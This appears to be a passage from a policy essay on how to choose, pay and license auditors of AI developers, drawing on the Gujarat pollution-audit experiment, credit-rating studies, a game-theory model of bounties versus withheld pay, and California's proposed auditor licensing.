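Comparing Illinois with other states wouldn't show whether its audits work either. The large developers that Illinois will audit also operate in California and New York, and when they repair a safeguard after an Illinois audit, the repair reaches users everywhere. Smaller developers, which face no audit, differ from large ones in too many ways to serve as a comparison group. The best baseline may be the large developers' own records from before 2028, if they keep enough of them.

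The Illinois reports could be more useful for evaluating auditors if they gave the date each deviation began. Suppose one auditor finds six deviations at a developer in 2028, and a different auditor finds five more in 2029 that already existed during the first audit. The developer had at least 11 deviations in 2028, so the first auditor found at most 6 of 11, or about 55 percent. The share could be much lower, since both auditors may have missed others.

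That calculation needs no planted faults and no audit beyond the one the law already requires. The auditor has to explain each deviation but doesn't have to say when it started, though the explanation could easily include that. The law also doesn't require a change of auditor, so a developer can hire the same firm every year, and that firm would have little reason to point out what it missed the year before.

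## Choosing, paying and licensing auditors by results

The Illinois law lets a developer choose its auditor, pay it directly and rehire it after it has missed something. Most audit markets work this way, so a strict auditor risks losing clients to an easier one. A government could change that by making an auditor's pay, assignments or licence depend on how accurate its work turns out to be. The best evidence on whether this works comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

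### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the more polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution and reports the readings to the plant and the state regulator. On paper, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

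*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains that hardly anyone trusted the reports. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors presumably weren't taking them all. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Industry then asked a court to scrap the audits because the regulator ignored them, but the court refused.

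The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They chose about half at random, or 233 plants according to 3ie, which helped fund the study, and changed four things there:

- The plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
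- An independent agency repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within two weeks and without warning.
- From the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how accurate these back-checks showed its readings to be.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the agency also made surprise back-checks at a random sample of those plants, which showed how accurate auditors were under the old incentives.

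Under the old system, auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) below the back-checks. Pollution changes from day to day, so an honest reading can differ from one taken two weeks later, but these differences should roughly cancel out on average. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings also fell just under the legal limit. In 29 percent of cases, the auditor reported that pollution was within the limit when the back-check showed that it wasn't.

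The new system closed 50 to 70 percent of the gap. False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6 percent. Auditors who worked at both kinds of plant reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so more training would not have solved the problem.

A separate survey about six months after the last audit visit found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an honest report because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Few studies of auditors measure the effect on the harm that audits are meant to reduce.

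The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered, because every plant in the new system got all four. Randomly assigning auditors stopped plants from replacing a strict one. The higher fee paid for real measurements and made the job profitable enough that auditors had a reason to keep it. Back-checks made lying risky, since the agency had an 89 percent chance of checking at least one reading if an auditor falsified ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the accuracy pay helped separately, but it doesn't come from the experiment's randomization. A government that adopted only one part, such as the central pool, couldn't count on the same results.

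AI safety is harder to back-check than pollution. A second technician can take a reading from the same chimney, but a second AI auditor needs the model, its safeguards and its logs as they were during the first audit, so the developer has to preserve them. Back-checking would work well enough for the missing filter in the earlier example, because both auditors can read the same configuration records, but less well for judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon. If auditors earned more for agreeing with the back-checker on such questions, they might learn to predict the back-checker's opinion instead of forming their own.

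### Ratings paid for by the rated

Credit ratings offer evidence of what happens when clients choose and pay their own assessors. A company that wants to borrow usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks also packaged loans and paid agencies to rate the packages. Scholl writes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a bank that couldn't get the top rating from one agency would go to a more compliant one.

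Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that tested for such bias. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the rated companies plausibly had more business at stake. If the gap came only from different methods, it shouldn't depend on how much business that agency could lose.

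Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one rating agency's internal surveillance team judged packages of debt more accurately than the team that dealt with the rating business, and that the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. At least some people at the agency therefore had a more accurate view of the debt than its ratings reflected.

Neither study assigned agencies to clients at random, so their evidence is weaker than that from the Gujarat experiment. For example, large clients may be harder to rate. But the findings are consistent, and the second study, like the Gujarat experiment, suggests that the agency's problem was partly that it lacked a motive to use what its staff knew.

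In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded the rating agencies to require payment in advance, so that an agency would keep its fee even if the client disliked the rating. But the client could still take its next deal to another agency. Gujarat's random assignment was a much bigger change because clients could no longer choose their auditor.

### Bounties and withheld pay

A government might instead pay AI auditors a bounty for every unsafe developer they catch, so that it pays only for results. However, good auditors also deter developers from behaving unsafely, which leaves the auditors with fewer bounties to earn.

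Suppose the bounty is 100 units, and an auditor can raise its detection rate by 60 percentage points if it spends another 20 units on effort. The expected reward for that effort is

bounty × gain in detection × share of developers that are unsafe

If half of developers are unsafe, the reward is 100 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 30, so the effort is worthwhile. If only a tenth are unsafe, the reward is 6 and the auditor loses money by trying. The effort pays only if more than a third of developers are unsafe.

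Planting faults could preserve the incentive. If a tenth of developers are unsafe and the government plants a fault in 30 percent of the audits of the others, auditors will have something to find in 37 percent of audits (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3). The expected reward rises to 22, just enough to justify the effort. The government would be paying bounties for faults it created, but this may be a reasonable price for keeping auditors alert.

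*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) compares bounties with a payment that every auditor receives but loses if it is found to have missed unsafe conduct. The paper's model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and uses evolutionary game theory, which describes how behaviour spreads when people copy more successful peers. A thorough auditor spends 1 unit more than a careless one and catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, while a careless one catches nothing. Companies see which kind of auditor they have before they decide how safe to be, but the government can't tell which kind an auditor is.

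With a government payment of 1.2 units, the model's formulas give auditors these average profits:

| Companies' conduct | Bounty, thorough auditor | Bounty, careless auditor | Withheld pay, thorough auditor | Withheld pay, careless auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

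A thorough auditor does better than a careless one only in the bottom row, and only with withheld pay. Companies behave safely under the thorough auditor, so it misses nothing and keeps its payment. The careless auditor loses its payment because its clients are unsafe and it doesn't notice.

The bounty does badly partly because, at 1.2 units, it is too small to cover the cost of thorough work even if every company is unsafe. A bounty above 1.67 units would cover it. But no bounty helps in the bottom row, because the companies behave safely whenever a thorough auditor arrives. Bova et al. conclude that spending more on bounties would not reduce risk.

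When companies sometimes respond to good auditing, withholding pay leads many auditors, but not all, to become thorough in the long run. If companies are safe regardless of the auditor, a careless auditor earns one unit more than a thorough one (top row of the table). Some auditors then relax, which lets unsafe conduct return.

Bounties also tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent faults, especially when developers are mostly safe. Accuracy pay can avoid this if it penalises false alarms as well as missed faults. An oversight body could use planted faults and clean cases to measure an auditor's detection rate, d, and false-alarm rate, f, and then pay

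bonus = maximum bonus × (d − f)

An auditor who reports a fault in every case, or in none, would earn nothing because d and f would be equal. An auditor with a 90 percent detection rate and a 10 percent false alarm rate would earn 80 percent of the maximum. The formula weights the two rates equally, but an oversight body that worried more about missed faults could give d more weight.

The model shows how an incentive can fail, but it contains no data on real auditors. Its main result also weakens when the number of AI companies falls from 50 to about ten, and fewer than ten companies develop the most advanced models. It seems realistic that developers know more about their auditors than the government does, since they work with them for weeks. But the payment rule assumes that the government eventually discovers every missed violation, which is much less realistic.

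### Private regulators with public targets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed giving private bodies more power than auditors usually have. In their "regulatory markets", the government sets target outcomes and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must buy the services of one of these regulators, which can penalise its clients. A regulator whose clients miss the targets can lose its licence. Companies choose between regulators, so the regulators have a reason to find cheaper and better ways to meet the targets.

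Fathom, a non-profit led by Andrew Freedman, supports a weaker version. As Scholl describes it, developers would use IVOs voluntarily in return for some protection from lawsuits. An IVO couldn't fine a client, so its main sanction would be to withhold certification, which would mean losing the client's fees.

Both versions need outcomes that the government can measure in time. If the government revoked a private regulator's licence after the first serious incident, it would act too late to prevent that incident and would also misjudge some regulators. Suppose the target is one serious incident per 100 developer-years, and each regulator has five clients for three years. A regulator that meets the target exactly would have a 14 percent chance of losing its licence (1 − e^(−0.15)), while one whose clients are ten times as dangerous would have a 22 percent chance of keeping it (e^(−1.5)).

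Scholl, an AI policy researcher, thinks IVOs would do the minimum the government required and compete on speed and price. In his view, the rating agencies acted in their own interest, because the penalty for inaccurate ratings was about a decade away and too small to threaten them, while a strict agency would have lost business immediately. He also doubts that AI customers would demand strict certifiers, since some of the harm from a disaster would fall on people other than the customers and developers.

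Freedman defends IVOs as a way to separate technical questions from political ones. The government would decide how much risk to accept, and independent experts would establish whether a system met that standard. Scholl quotes the claim that this could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics, and replies that vaccines are safe but their safety record hasn't kept them out of politics. Freedman's argument is a good reason to keep ministers from editing test results, but it doesn't answer the objection about incentives, because an IVO free of political pressure can still depend on its clients for money.

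The model of withheld pay can show how much Scholl's objection matters. Let g be the payment an auditor could lose and v the chance that the government discovers a miss. Let δ be the value today of one unit lost when the penalty arrives, and c the cost of being thorough, including lost business. If thorough auditing makes clients behave, as in the bottom row of the table, it is the better choice for the auditor when

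g · v · δ > c

In Bova et al., v, δ and c are all 1, so any payment above 1 unit works. But if the government discovers only half of the misses, v falls to 0.5. If the penalty comes after ten years and the auditor discounts the future by 10 percent a year, δ falls to 0.39. If strict auditors also lose 3 units of business to more lenient competitors, c rises to 4. The payment would then have to exceed about 21 units. These figures are invented, but they show how delay and clients' freedom to choose their auditor can make a workable incentive too expensive for any government to fund.

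Random assignment would bring c back to 1, since a strict auditor would no longer lose clients. Planted faults would reveal misses within weeks instead of years. Even the thorough auditor finds only 60 percent of planted faults, so if the government planted a fault in 30 percent of audits and withheld pay whenever the auditor missed it, the payment would have to exceed 1 / (0.3 × 0.6), or about 5.6 units. This would still be expensive, but it is about a quarter of the payment needed without these measures, and it would not take a real disaster to reveal the mistake.

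Scholl objects that random assignment removes the competition that is supposed to improve auditing. The Gujarat results suggest that auditors can respond to incentives from whoever pays them, even when clients cannot choose their auditor. But those auditors measured pollution with known methods, whereas AI auditors still need to invent some of theirs.

An oversight body could keep some competition by giving better auditors more work. It could still draw lots for each audit, but set each auditor's chances in proportion to its measured detection rate. Three auditors with detection rates of 80, 60 and 40 percent would get about 44, 33 and 22 percent of the audits. Developers couldn't choose the easiest auditor, and an auditor that invented a better test would get more assignments.

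The scores would need to be based on many planted faults, because small tests can't reliably rank good auditors. If a large bonus or most of the available work depended on one small test, auditors would gain or lose mainly by luck. Averaging several years of results would help, but would also make it harder for new auditors to enter the market.

In the model, direct government inspection reduces risk more than private auditing does at the same detection rate, because the government never becomes careless. But government inspection also slows companies down when the risks are too low to justify it. Private auditors do this less, because they stop investing in detection when it is unprofitable. The assumption that a government stays vigilant is optimistic, since Gujarat's regulator had legal powers and yearly reports but barely reviewed the reports.

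### California's recommendations and the money for audits

Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised California on the recommendations that Governor Newsom announced on 18 November 2026. The proposals in the state Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, resemble regulatory markets in some ways. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

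Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and assess developers continually. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they would have sufficient access to the models and give the state unredacted findings. This would be a large change from the enacted SB 813, under which hiring an IVO is voluntary. A state official could compare two IVOs' unredacted findings on the same developer to estimate what each had missed.

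CalMatters reports that the state could revoke the licences of IVOs that lacked independence or technical expertise. Both are inputs to an audit, so an IVO with no conflicts of interest and well-qualified staff could meet these conditions while missing most of the faults in its clients' systems. Legislators could fix this by adding a ground for revocation, such as repeated failure to find faults that a competent auditor should find.

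The report raises the idea that the state might assign auditors itself, which could make them less worried about pleasing AI companies. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the companies keep working with them. Assigning auditors by lot would remove much of that pressure. If officials chose each auditor individually, auditors might feel some pressure to please the officials instead.

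How auditors are paid is a separate problem from how they are assigned. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood took no fee for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 of AI model credits METR used. OpenAI, the company under investigation, could therefore have limited how much of its own evidence the investigators were able to analyse, though the payment isn't evidence that they softened their conclusions.

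A central pool like Gujarat's could pay for both auditors' time and their computing. California's report instead proposes a surcharge on audit fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. Developers would apparently still pay their auditors directly, so the surcharge would not make auditors less dependent on them. It could even discourage thorough audits slightly, since a 10 percent surcharge would add $200,000 to the price of a $2 million audit but only $20,000 to that of a $200,000 audit. A levy based on a developer's revenue would avoid this. But if the state let auditors use CalCompute, they might need fewer credits from the companies they examine.

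None of this is law yet, and legislators were not due back in Sacramento until 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous models. The statement CalMatters quotes doesn't mention licences for auditors.

### A PCAOB for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, which would resemble the PCAOB. But when Congress created the PCAOB, it let companies keep choosing and paying their auditors. Three former chairmen of the SEC, the markets regulator, testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

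An exact copy of the PCAOB would therefore add a penalty for bad work without removing the reward for pleasing clients. Evidence that PCAOB inspections improved some audits suggests that the penalty is worth adding. But an AI inspectorate would have only a few audits a year to inspect and no long-settled standards to judge them against, so it seems more important to control from the start who assigns and pays the auditors, before a few firms come to depend on a few large clients.

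The body should also do back-checks and planted-fault tests itself, or pay someone other than the auditors to do them. If the auditors ran them, firms that all expected to be tested could agree to keep the planted faults easy to find. Developers would have to help set up the faults and might want a friendly auditor to pass, so the testers should watch for leaks. One sign of a leak would be an auditor that finds nearly every planted fault but misses similar real ones that back-checks later uncover.

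### Revoking a licence before a disaster

An oversight body can show that an auditor is incompetent without waiting for a disaster. It could plant 20 faults of a kind that any licensed auditor ought to find, and fail an auditor that found 12 or fewer. That auditor would then take a second test with 20 new faults, and would lose its licence only if it failed again.

| True detection rate | Chance of failing the first test | Chance of losing the licence |
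|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 65% | 40% | 16% |
| 50% | 87% | 75% |
| 40% | 98% | 96% |

If 80 percent is adequate and ten adequate auditors are tested every year, this rule would wrongly revoke about one licence a century. It would catch most bad auditors, but many mediocre ones would keep their licences. A stricter pass mark would catch more mediocre auditors but also remove more adequate ones, which could be harmful in a field with few auditors.

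An auditor that failed the test would probably argue that the faults were unfair. The body could prepare for this by publishing the types of fault in advance, but not their locations, and by first checking that other qualified auditors can find them with the same access and hours. It should also include cases without faults.

Missed real faults can support a revocation too, but one miss is weak evidence, because an adequate auditor with 80 percent detection still misses a fifth of faults. Missing three out of three is stronger evidence, because such an auditor would do that less than 1 percent of the time (0.2³ = 0.008) if the faults are unrelated and no harder to find than average. This also assumes that the body chose which audits to recheck before it knew the results. If it searched hundreds of an auditor's old cases until it found three misses, they would show very little.

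Proving dishonesty takes less statistical evidence. If an auditor reports a test and the developer's logs prove that nobody ran it, that one case should be enough for the oversight body to act. Gujarat's rules allow the regulator to strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports and to void its reports on other plants. The second penalty is sensible, because an auditor who invented one result may have invented others. But the rules were in force throughout the years when auditors routinely filed false readings, so severe penalties evidently did little while hardly anyone checked the readings.

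The threat of revoking a license is also credible only if other auditors can take over the work. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would remain. A regulator with only three licensed AI auditors would face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. It could start with milder steps, such as giving a failing auditor no new clients or limiting it to the kinds of audit in which it still tests well. Meanwhile, other auditors could recheck its clean reports, beginning with those on the most capable models still in use.
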